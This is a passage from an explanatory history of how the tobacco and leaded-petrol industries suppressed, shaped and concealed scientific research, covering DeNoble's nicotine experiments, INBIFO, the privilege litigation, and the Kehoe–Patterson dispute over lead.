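Other scientists had already published at least three similar papers on rats and nicotine. They had used food to encourage the rats to press, so it was hard to tell whether the rats wanted nicotine or connected it with a meal. DeNoble's group used no food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The group's rats, about 18 in all, still pressed for nicotine, and they pressed more often when the doses were smaller.

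The group then gave rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's action in the brain, and the rats did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's action elsewhere in the body but not in the brain, kept pressing. The rats were evidently pressing for nicotine's effect on the brain.

This did not prove that cigarettes are addictive. Rats would not work as hard for nicotine as for cocaine, and DeNoble explained to managers in memos that a drug can pass this test without being addictive. (The test can also understate how strongly people are drawn to a drug, since alcohol is a weak reinforcer in rats too.) But the US National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same procedure to judge whether people might abuse a drug, so outside scientists would have taken the result seriously.

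In January 1983, after a review that included the legal department in New York, the company let DeNoble submit a paper on the experiments to *Psychopharmacology*. The journal accepted it and planned to publish it that September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it because, as he remembered it, the New York office thought the timing was wrong. They also refused to let the group publish a study by his colleague Paul Mele, which found that rats became tolerant of nicotine and needed larger doses for the same effect.

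Managers encouraged DeNoble to publish only one study. In it, the group stopped giving nicotine to rats that had been receiving high doses, and the rats' behaviour did not change, which suggested that nicotine caused no physical dependence. A memo recommending DeNoble for promotion called this finding "most important for PM and the industry".

Philip Morris seems to have believed the findings it kept secret, rather than sincerely doubting them and merely fearing juries. Its search for a nicotine substitute made sense only if smokers wanted nicotine's effect on the brain, and it followed up on DeNoble's secret results. His group had found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect. Rats kept pressing a lever for the two chemicals combined, even at doses too small to work alone. Executives asked which ratio worked best. A colleague then found that the levels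 of the two chemicals in existing brands predicted how well they sold. DeNoble did not know whether the company ever used the finding to design a cigarette.

In late 1982 DeNoble presented the research to executives in New York. He recalled a single question, from Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". A year later Shep Pollack, the president of Philip Morris USA, watched the rats and asked whether their behavior meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

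In January 1984 the company told DeNoble to expand the laboratory, but on 5 April his manager told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble testified, from memory, that the company said this was because the work contradicted the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date, and in 1985 Philip Morris refused him permission to publish. He accepted that a company may withhold research while it patents a product, but he thought Philip Morris was withholding this work because it disliked the result. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission and spoke at scientific meetings. A company lawyer sent a letter threatening action. One paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press, but they withdrew the self-administration paper for a second time. It was still unpublished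 when DeNoble testified, more than twenty years after the journal had accepted it.

### A laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris did other sensitive work outside the United States. In 1969 its head of research, Helmut Wakeham, proposed a laboratory for animal experiments, arguing that the company had to know more about its products than anyone else. The chief executive, Joseph Cullman, was wary of doing such work in America but agreed to contract research in Europe. In 1970 the company bought INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary. Wakeham described it as a place to do "things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

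From 1972, INBIFO's reports passed through an intermediary, Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor of environmental medicine. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* puts his income from Philip Morris at $150,000 a year from the 1980s. Cigarette samples went to Cologne through Switzerland to avoid written contact between the institute and the American company. Thomas Osdene, the research director who had helped stop DeNoble's paper, left a handwritten note asking for important documents to be sent to his home, where he would "act on them & destroy".

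INBIFO studied the smoke that non-smokers breathe. A smoker draws mainstream smoke through the cigarette, while sidestream smoke drifts off the burning end and makes up most of the smoke in a room. In an experiment reported in 1982, the institute exposed rats to one kind or the other for 21 days. All the rats were exhausted at the end of each day. The mainstream group recovered by the next morning, but the sidestream groups still had shaggy fur and "whistling and rattling sounds" in their breathing, according to the institute's observations quoted in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*. The sidestream groups also had worse damage to the lining of the nose. The scientists estimated that mainstream smoke would have to be three times as concentrated to cause reactions as strong.

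Three weeks of heavy exposure in rats cannot show how much harm a smoky office does to people, because the air in a room dilutes the smoke. But the finding was relevant to the industry's public dispute over secondhand smoke. In 1981 the industry had attacked Takeshi Hirayama's study of lung cancer in the wives of Japanese smokers, and a year later it had its own evidence that sidestream smoke was more toxic than mainstream smoke.

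INBIFO produced more than 800 internal reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but it appears to have published no paper on it until 1994. Its published work included a study linking lung cancer to green tea and others questioning how scientists measured exposure to smoke. The secrecy eased later, and in 1997 a Philip Morris executive urged colleagues to send some of INBIFO's studies of second-hand smoke to journals.

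In 2001 two Swiss anti-smoking campaigners publicised Rylander's links with the industry, and he sued them for libel. In December 2003 a Geneva court ruled that they had proved their allegations.

### The animal laboratory at Reynolds

In the year Philip Morris bought INBIFO, it also complained about a rival's laboratory in America. Mark Gehan's *Report of Special Master* (1997) collects the evidence. A Minnesota court had appointed Gehan, a lawyer, as special master to handle one part of a case, the examination of disputed documents.

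The state's lawyers offered as evidence a 1968 memo in which Wakeham described a "gentlemans agreement" between the companies not to do biological experiments on smoke in their own laboratories. R.J. Reynolds did them anyway. According to a 1970 memo by D. G. Felton, a scientist at British American Tobacco, Cullman complained to the president of Reynolds, and a "sudden reorganization" there closed the biological section. The closure later became known as the "mouse house" incident.

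Felton worked for neither company, so his account is second-hand. If it is right, the research was suppressed because of what it might reveal, regardless of what the animal experiments had shown so far. Other documents suggest the same motive. In 1980 a Philip Morris research executive sent Lorillard a list of subjects for the industry to avoid, including any attempt to "relate human disease to smoking".

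Edwin Jacob, a longtime lawyer for the Council for Tobacco Research, gave Gehan a more innocent reason for the lack of in-house research. He said the companies expected the public to dismiss favourable results from their own laboratories and to exaggerate any hint of harm. That is a sensible reason to pay outside scientists but does not explain why one company would object to another's experiments. Gehan thought it unlikely that the companies had all avoided such work by coincidence. He heard no evidence at his hearings that any of them had done significant research outside the Council, although Philip Morris had by then owned INBIFO for 27 years.

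### How lawyers vetted and shielded the science

British tobacco scientists who toured the American industry in 1964 reported that a committee of lawyers set the industry's policy on both research and lawsuits, and that the lawyers were the most powerful people they met. In an unsigned 1978 note from Lorillard's files, the writer complained that the companies had again let the lawyers direct the industry's science.

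In 1976 S. J. Green, a scientist at British American Tobacco, explained that the lawyers had influence because the companies hoped to avoid liability in particular cases by denying that smoking caused disease in general. An admission would have given sick smokers part of what they needed to prove in court. In 1980 British American Tobacco considered admitting that smoking caused disease, because hardly any independent scientist or doctor believed its denials, but according to a company paper it faced the "severe constraint of the American legal position".

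Lawyers could also help keep research secret by handling it. If a company chemist finds a new cause of cancer in smoke and reports it to the head of research, a smoker who sues can demand the report in discovery. If the report goes to the company's lawyer instead, the company can claim that it was part of a request for legal advice. A judge may reject that claim, but only after someone learns that the document exists and challenges the claim. In 1979 Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed using attorney-client privilege to protect scientific reports from the company's affiliate, British American Tobacco. Under his plan, British American would send the reports without separating those meant for litigation from the rest.

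The joint defence privilege also let companies fighting the same lawsuits share confidential legal papers without losing the protection, and none of them could waive the privilege for the others. When Liggett, one of the smaller companies, settled with Minnesota, the other companies could still claim privilege over papers in Liggett's files.

Lawyers spent about six months of 1983 in DeNoble's department at Philip Morris, copying its documents. His managers also asked him to review outside reports that called nicotine addictive, and to write the reviews as if he had never seen the company's own research. They wanted a spokesman to be able to answer the reports without drawing on anything the company knew.

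### Sarokin's ruling and the box from "Mr Butts"

In 1992 Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, tried to open some of the lawyers' files on the Council's special projects. In *Haines v. Liggett Group* he applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. Under his test, the smoker's side had to offer initial evidence that the companies were committing or planning a fraud when they consulted their lawyers, and that the lawyers' help furthered the fraud or was closely related to it. An appeals court vacated the order the same year, holding that the companies must have a chance to present their own evidence before a court took the privilege away. The Minnesota court later used Sarokin's test.

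The first files to reach the public came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal. Cummings and Pollay recount in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that in 1988 a law firm representing Brown & Williamson hired him to help review millions of pages and identify those that could most harm the company in court. He kept copies of thousands of pages after the firm laid him off in 1992. The next year Williams, a heavy smoker, learned that he had serious heart disease. He blamed it on the stress of what he had read and threatened to sue the firm unless it settled, and the firm sued him for theft.

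On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. Two weeks later DeNoble told the same subcommittee about his experiments on rats. On 12 May Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received an unsolicited box of the papers Williams had copied. The return address was "Mr Butts", the name of a talking cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

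In a July 1963 memo among the Brown & Williamson papers, Addison Yeaman, then the company's chief lawyer, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". Glantz and his colleagues published a series of articles on the papers in 1995 and then a book, *The Cigarette Papers*. According to Cummings and Pollay, President Clinton later said that the published summaries had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug.

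The box was a poor sample of the company's files because the firm had looked for the most damaging papers, and historians also needed the routine ones.

### Minnesota and the 1998 settlements

The state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross had sued the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and their lawyers demanded far more files. The companies claimed privilege over many of them. In May 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick found enough initial evidence of fraud for the court to inspect disputed documents in private. He wrote that the companies should not be able to advertise research that helped them while claiming privilege for research that might not. Gehan then held three days of hearings in July to let the companies rebut the evidence.

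Gehan found that the companies had rebutted the charge that the Council's scientific board chose its grants to give the industry cover. But he concluded that a committee of company lawyers effectively controlled the industry's research outside the board's grant programme, and picked projects for use in lawsuits, hearings and publicity. He held that the crime-fraud exception applied to the lawyers' direction of research.

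He defined fraud broadly. He relied partly on a Minnesota consumer law under which a misleading statement could be unlawful even if it deceived nobody, and he counted failing to do proper safety research, or to warn customers of bad results, as fraud. He also needed to find only that fraud was more likely than not. He left the main questions to the trial, so his report was not a verdict on the companies.

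The disputed papers came from Liggett's files and were divided into 14 groups, which Gehan mostly judged by samples. He recommended rejecting the privilege claims for five groups, including scientific papers, recommendations for special projects and material about public statements. A letter passing laboratory results to a lawyer, for example, would not stay secret. He upheld the claims for the other nine groups, which mostly held legal advice on subjects such as lawsuits, advertising rules and government regulation.

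The case ended in 1998 with a settlement that required the companies to place their documents, about 33 million pages in all, in public depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. Later that year the Master Settlement Agreement, between the major companies and a group of American states, required most of the companies to also put their documents on the internet. In 2001 the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, gave the university library in San Francisco $15 million to build a permanent electronic archive.

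Researchers could now compare what a company published with what it had written privately. INBIFO scientists, for example, had concluded in published papers that common cigarette additives were not toxic. Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues examined that research alongside the internal documents in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (2011) and concluded that readers could not take it at face value. Scholars still use the archive, and the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Tobacco Industry Influence Bibliography* lists a July 2026 paper that searched it for evidence of the industry's influence on breast cancer research.

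### The racketeering judgment

The US government brought its own case in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law best known for its use against organised crime. The government had to prove that the companies had worked together in a lasting scheme and committed a pattern of frauds. Judge Gladys Kessler heard evidence for nine months and ruled for the government on 17 August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,700 pages.

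Many of her findings concerned research. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her conclusion that over about fifty years the companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. She found that they did so to protect their public positions, defend themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. She wrote that different companies had done these things at different times, so the finding does not mean that every company did all of them, and she did not hold Liggett liable. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) quotes her finding that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role".

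Kessler set out the remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*. She barred the companies from further fraud and from describing cigarettes as "light", "mild" or "low tar". They had to publish corrective statements on five subjects:

- the harm smoking does to health
- the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine
- the lack of any significant health benefit from "light" cigarettes
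- the companies' design of cigarettes to control the delivery of nicotine
- the harm from second-hand smoke

She also ordered them to keep their document websites running until September 2016 and to add papers from later lawsuits. If a company withheld a document as privileged, it had to list the document with enough detail for an opponent to challenge the claim. This made it harder to hide research by sending it to a lawyer, because outsiders could see that the document existed.

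The companies did not have to pay for treating smokers. The government once demanded $130 billion for a programme to help people quit, but later reduced its demands to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. CSP Daily News' *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit* reported that Kessler said she had no authority to order such a programme.

The companies appealed, and in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) a federal appeals court upheld the finding of fraud and the ban on misleading advertising. It dismissed the orders against the Council and the Tobacco Institute because both had closed, and it found some of the other orders too broad. The two sides then argued for years over the corrective statements. The American Lung Association's *10 Appalling Tobacco Facts* notes that the statements ran in newspapers and on television only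 in 2017 and 2018, at least 11 years after Kessler ordered them.

### What only the documents could show

By 1964, epidemiologists had proved without these files, in publicly available papers, that smoking causes lung cancer. The files showed what the companies believed and what they were trying to do.

In 1958 three British tobacco scientists visited companies and researchers in America and asked how widely people accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. Everyone they met accepted it except one man, who did not work for a tobacco company. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Yet in 1984 the chairman of Reynolds said on national television that nobody knew whether cigarettes caused cancer.

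The industry's own advisers recognized flaws in its public arguments. In 1979 Peter Lee, the statistician who later published the industry's study of Japanese couples, reviewed a Tobacco Institute pamphlet for British American Tobacco. The pamphlet suggested that factors other than smoking might explain smokers' diseases. Lee replied that heavy smokers had at least 20 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so any other factor had to be at least as strongly linked to the disease and closely correlated with smoking. A gene that only doubled the risk could not explain the difference. Lee called the pamphlet's double standard "blatantly unscientific".

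Documents exchanged by executives are better evidence of intent than one scientist's opinion. In 1970 Wakeham, the head of research, sent Cullman, the head of the company, a memo about the purpose of the Council's programme. He wrote that the companies were interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegations" against cigarettes.

The table gives the time between an internal document or result and its publication.

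| What people inside the industry knew or found | Inside | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tobacco scientists accepted that smoking causes lung cancer | 1958 | by 1997 | up to 39 years |
| Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer called nicotine addictive | 1963 | 1994 | 31 years |
| Rats at Philip Morris worked for nicotine's effect on the brain | 1982 | 1994 | 12 years |
| INBIFO found sidestream smoke more toxic to rats than mainstream smoke | 1982 | 2004 | 22 years |

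The longest delay did the least damage to science because the public evidence on lung cancer was already strong. It mattered more in smokers' lawsuits, where the companies' knowledge was at issue. The companies also had experimental results on nicotine and sidestream smoke that outside scientists lacked. INBIFO's results were still in company files when the industry attacked the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke.

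## Leaded petrol: one industry laboratory holds nearly all the data

For about forty years, most American research on lead in the general population came from one laboratory in Cincinnati, funded by the makers of leaded petrol. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also the medical director of the company that sold the lead. The makers came much closer to controlling the evidence on their product than tobacco companies did. Tobacco companies never controlled the evidence on lung cancer, because any doctor could interview the many smokers in hospitals.

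### What lead did in an engine, and who profited

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but with the ordinary petrol of the 1920s it also made the mixture burn too fast. Drivers heard this as a knock, and it could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, put the speed of burning at sixty or seventy times the normal rate, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

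In December 1921 Kettering's colleague Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock. Two to four grams treated a gallon and cost about a penny (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). General Motors put leaded petrol on sale in February 1923. It then joined the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey in a new business, the Ethyl Corporation. The brand name left out the word "lead". Midgley had calculated that the additive could capture a fifth of the American petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

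Other additives also stopped knock. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, but in a 1922 paper he had written that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. A few months after his speech, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately that petrol blended with benzene was "equal or superior" to leaded petrol. Kovarik calls the public claim deceit, and the documents support that charge against Midgley. Kettering was more candid. He told the 1925 conference that alcohols allowed high compression without knock, but said the industry could not get the same result with most of its fuel. Lead also had commercial advantages. A gallon needed 10 to 20% alcohol but only a few grams of lead, and Ethyl owned the patents on using lead.

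### The deaths of 1924

Scientists had questioned the safety of leaded petrol before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the makers had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

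General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces the contract through its revisions. The first version, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed, which allowed a private company to veto a government study of its own product.

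In late October 1924, five workers died within days at Standard Oil's experimental plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Men had also died at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. Workers called the DuPont plant the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, put the total at 11 to 15 deaths by May 1925, while Kovarik's figures for the three plants add up to at least 19.

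Midgley blamed the workers for carelessness. Although he had recently spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning, he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he would take no risk by doing so every day.

The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth man died at Bayway. The Bureau described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading experts on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol despite the findings.

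### The Surgeon General's conference

On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought together companies, trade unionists, doctors and health officials in Washington. He told them that no federal law let him restrict a substance like tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. The makers suspended sales that month, and the conference had to consider what evidence should allow sales to resume.

Kehoe, then a young assistant professor in his second year of working for the industry, reported on animals he had treated with leaded petrol. He had kept untreated animals for comparison, but they had absorbed lead too. During bad weather his staff had moved all the animals into a room where the company stored returned cans of tetraethyl lead. Dust from the cans had got into the air and probably the food. Kehoe said openly that the mistake had spoiled the experiment.

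Henderson thought this was useful because if lead could escape from old cans into animals that nobody meant to expose, it could do the same in garages and streets. He also used earlier measurements of carbon monoxide in New York to estimate how much exhaust a person breathed in heavy traffic, and how much lead that exhaust would carry. Assuming that all the lead left the engine, the dose was about half a milligram over ten hours. One authority put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning at one milligram.

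Hamilton's objection was about enforcement. She accepted that a good employer could reduce the risk inside a factory, although she knew of no lead trade that had become entirely safe. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She wanted chemists to look for a substitute, as British chemists had done in the middle of the First World War. After a solvent used on fighter planes killed 12 workers, they found a replacement within about a year.

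Howard, speaking for the makers, called the discovery of tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". Kehoe made the more effective argument. He promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said it should not discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, considers this argument the industry's main defence for the next four decades. Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on the critics, so if the harm took twenty years to appear, the company could keep selling leaded petrol all that time without breaking its promise. A New York hospital director proposed the opposite rule, that the makers should withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it to be safe.

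Most public health officials at the conference did not side with Henderson or Hamilton. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. That was an accurate account of the evidence in 1925, and much of the doubt was genuine, because leaded petrol had been on sale for about two years, too short a time for slow poisoning to show up in the statistics.

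### How further study passed to the industry

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts, paid for entirely from public funds. The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
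| Factory workers with heavy exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious cases of lead poisoning. To estimate the wider public's exposure, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Independent scientists who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected, although traffic was also far heavier by then.

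In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided it was regulated. It also warned that wider use might create a hazard its study could not detect, and that small amounts of stored lead might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General.

That research never took place. Sales resumed in 1926, and the Public Health Service declined to fund more studies. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work under the Service's supervision. This gave the company that sold leaded petrol control of the only long-term study of it, which Kehoe ran, though it may have looked like a sensible way to save public money.

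### Kehoe's argument

The industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe and paid his salary, except for a dollar a year from the university. He became president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association and won many professional honours. In a letter to the university's president, he described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe standards for lead.

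His case for leaded petrol rested on four premises:

1. Lead is a natural part of the human body.
2. The body balances the lead it takes in against the lead it excretes.
3. Lead harms people only above a certain threshold.
4. Nobody has shown harm below that threshold.

Kehoe added that the public's exposure was far below the threshold, and concluded that leaded petrol was safe.

For the second premise, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, some of them for years. He found that in most cases they came to excrete as much lead as they took in. The finding may well have been right, but it didn't show that they were healthy, because intake and excretion can balance while the body still holds a large amount of lead.

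The threshold also came partly from these experiments. Kehoe judged that people could safely breathe air with about 100 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per cubic metre. In 1966 he testified that infants and very young children did not develop lead poisoning if their blood held less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams, or roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre). American health authorities now act when a child's blood reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. Kehoe's figure was so high partly because he counted only illness that a doctor could recognise as lead poisoning, and not subtler effects such as slightly slower learning.

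The fourth premise was also weak, because a lack of evidence for harm is reassuring only if people have looked for it. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, states that industry supplied virtually all the money for lead research for fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. With so little funding for anyone else, Ethyl had little independent work to answer for decades, and Kehoe would not have needed to suppress unwelcome studies.

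### Why the comparison groups failed

The first premise depended on comparisons between people exposed to tetraethyl lead and people who supposedly were not. Kehoe first compared men who handled it at the Dayton plant with other workers there. The other workers also had lead in their bodies, and he took this as a sign that lead in the body was normal.

Critics objected that anyone who worked in the plant would pick up lead, much as Kehoe's animals had in 1925. He therefore travelled to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any such factory. He found lead in the villagers too, and declared the matter proved. But he had also found lead in the pottery they cooked in and ate from, so they were another exposed group.

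A contaminated comparison group can hide almost all of an effect. Suppose that garage workers have 30 units of lead in their bodies, office clerks have 25, and people before industry had 0.25. Comparing the workers with the clerks would suggest that garage work adds 5 units to a natural 25, when both groups actually have about a hundred times the natural amount. The comparison might still identify a badly run garage, so Kehoe's methods had some use in protecting workers, but they could not show what a human body was like without industrial lead.

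Ordinary laboratories of the period had the same problem, because their air, instruments and chemicals contained lead. This made every measurement a little too high and distorted the cleanest samples most. Kehoe could therefore have made his mistake honestly. Other lead specialists made it too, but unlike Kehoe, few of them had a sponsor whose business depended on the mistake going undetected.

### Patterson's clean samples

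Clair Patterson, a geochemist, came to the subject by way of meteorites. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mixture of lead isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in a meteorite can reveal the age of the solar system. In Patterson, in *Duck Soup and Lead*| he remembered

 his supervisor, Harrison Brown, promising that the measurement would be "duck soup", meaning easy. Patterson did eventually put the Earth's age at about 4.6 billion years, but only after a long struggle with contamination.

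The samples contained very little lead, and more kept getting in from the air, the water, and Patterson's clothes and hands. He built a laboratory with filtered air, where staff wore gowns and masks and purified every chemical. He could then measure how much lead a sample really contained. He also realised from the contamination that there was far more lead in the modern environment than geology could explain.

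Lead from different ores has different mixtures of isotopes, which helped him trace where the contamination came from. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* describes a site 500 miles north of Los Angeles where the contamination was 10 to 100 times worse than at sea. The isotope mixture there matched Los Angeles air and samples of petrol, but not the lead in prehistoric sediments off the California coast.

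In 1965 Patterson estimated in a medical journal, *Archives of Environmental Health*, that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. A radio interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *About science; About lead in the atmosphere*, gives the figures as about 200 milligrams in the average American and 2 milligrams in a 70-kilogram person without contamination. Scientists could measure the larger figure, but the smaller one was calculated from how calcium, strontium and barium pass from the environment into the body. Patterson also put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, at least 2,000 times as much.

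Later research supports Patterson. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of pre-industrial blood. American children in the late 1970s had nearly a thousand times that, so Patterson's estimate of 100 times may have been too low.

He had weaker evidence for his claim that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", because he had measured contamination rather than illness. He argued that a poison's effects usually increase gradually with the dose, so classic lead poisoning was probably the extreme end of a range. This was a good reason to look for harm at lower levels, but few people had done so by 1965.

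The journal sent Patterson's manuscript to Kehoe for review. Kehoe called him "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publication, so that readers could see Patterson's faults. In his letter, Kehoe conceded that people had changed the mineral content of their own bodies, which is hard to reconcile with his first premise. He argued that the body had adapted. Patterson thought a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for humans to evolve a defence.

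### The Senate hearing of 1966

The two men testified a week apart in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee on pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers, traffic police or filling station workers were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. When Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe replied that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive".

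Kehoe's evidence included measurements showing that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War. According to Needleman, Kehoe's laboratory had taken more of its early samples near factories and more of its later ones elsewhere, which could have produced the fall by itself. Patterson told the senators that the National Air Sampling Network, a separate body, had found lead rising in the same city. The network's measurements gave outsiders a way to check the industry's figures, as the committee of 1926 had wanted public research to do.

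Patterson also attacked the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry on a study of three cities. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to separate natural, typical and contaminated levels of lead, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

### What happened to Patterson

The fullest account of the reaction to Patterson's 1965 paper comes from Needleman, a lead researcher who admired him. Visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money in what he called an attempt to "buy me out". He refused. Afterwards, neither the Public Health Service nor the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, renewed its long-standing contract with him. Some trustees of his university, Caltech, tried to have him dismissed.

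Needleman's source for all this is a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992, recalling the events more than a quarter of a century later. Patterson would have known that his contracts had ended, but Needleman cites no document from Ethyl, the Institute or the trustees that gives a reason. Kovarik states as fact that Patterson lost his funding because of his stand, but this is an inference. It is plausible, especially for the Institute, whose members sold leaded petrol. The Public Health Service may have had a separate reason, because Patterson had accused it of violating its duties. Patterson found other funders, who paid for work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments that confirmed his findings.

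The record of his exclusion from an official panel is better, but it also has a gap. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to review lead in the air. Patterson was not on the panel, and neither were John Goldsmith and Harry Schroeder

Goldsmith and Schroeder also worried about low levels of exposure, and an Academy employee told a reporter that people there thought the two might disrupt the work. Needleman reports no such remark about Patterson, so we can only guess why he was absent.

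The review's consultants included Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl. A DuPont scientist who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless wrote two important sections. T. J. Chow, another consultant, who had worked on lead in Greenland ice, complained about the conflicts of interest. The panel found no conclusive evidence that lead in air contributed to lead in blood at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, and the industry publicised this as a finding that leaded petrol was safe. The Academy did appoint Patterson to its next lead committee, and he wrote a dissenting chapter in its 1980 report.

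### The phase-out

Health research was only one reason lead left American petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three other pollutants by 90%. General Motors favoured the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that lead would ruin, so it needed unleaded petrol. It no longer profited from the lead additive because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. From 1975, new cars with converters ran on unleaded fuel.

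In 1973 the EPA also issued a rule, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in the remaining petrol. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how much they needed independent scientists' advice and research that the industry had not paid for.

Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of appeal judges threw the rule out as arbitrary. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary, so the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before acting. The ruling ended the arrangement Kehoe had proposed in 1925, under which the public had to prove damage before the company would stop.

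The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. By January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. According to Kovarik, average blood lead in children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Adult levels fell from 13.1 in 1976–1980 to 0.93 in 2017–2020, according to *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*. Petrol accounts for only part of the fall, because manufacturers also took lead out of paint, pipes and food cans. Researchers have since found harm to children's learning at levels far below Kehoe's threshold.

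Other countries took longer. Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, almost a century after the Washington conference. Chen and colleagues estimate that leaded petrol had released more than nine million tonnes of lead by then. Much of it remains in soil and returns to the air as dust. About 30 to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles still comes from old leaded petrol.

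Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) used hair to trace lead exposure over a century in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. They asked people in the Salt Lake City area of Utah for new samples and for hair that their families had kept from their childhood.

| Period | Average lead in hair (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1916–1959 | 43.0 |
| 1960–1969 | 60.5 |
| 1970–1979 | 49.7 |
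| 1980–1989 | 14.9 |
| 1990–1999 | 9.6 |
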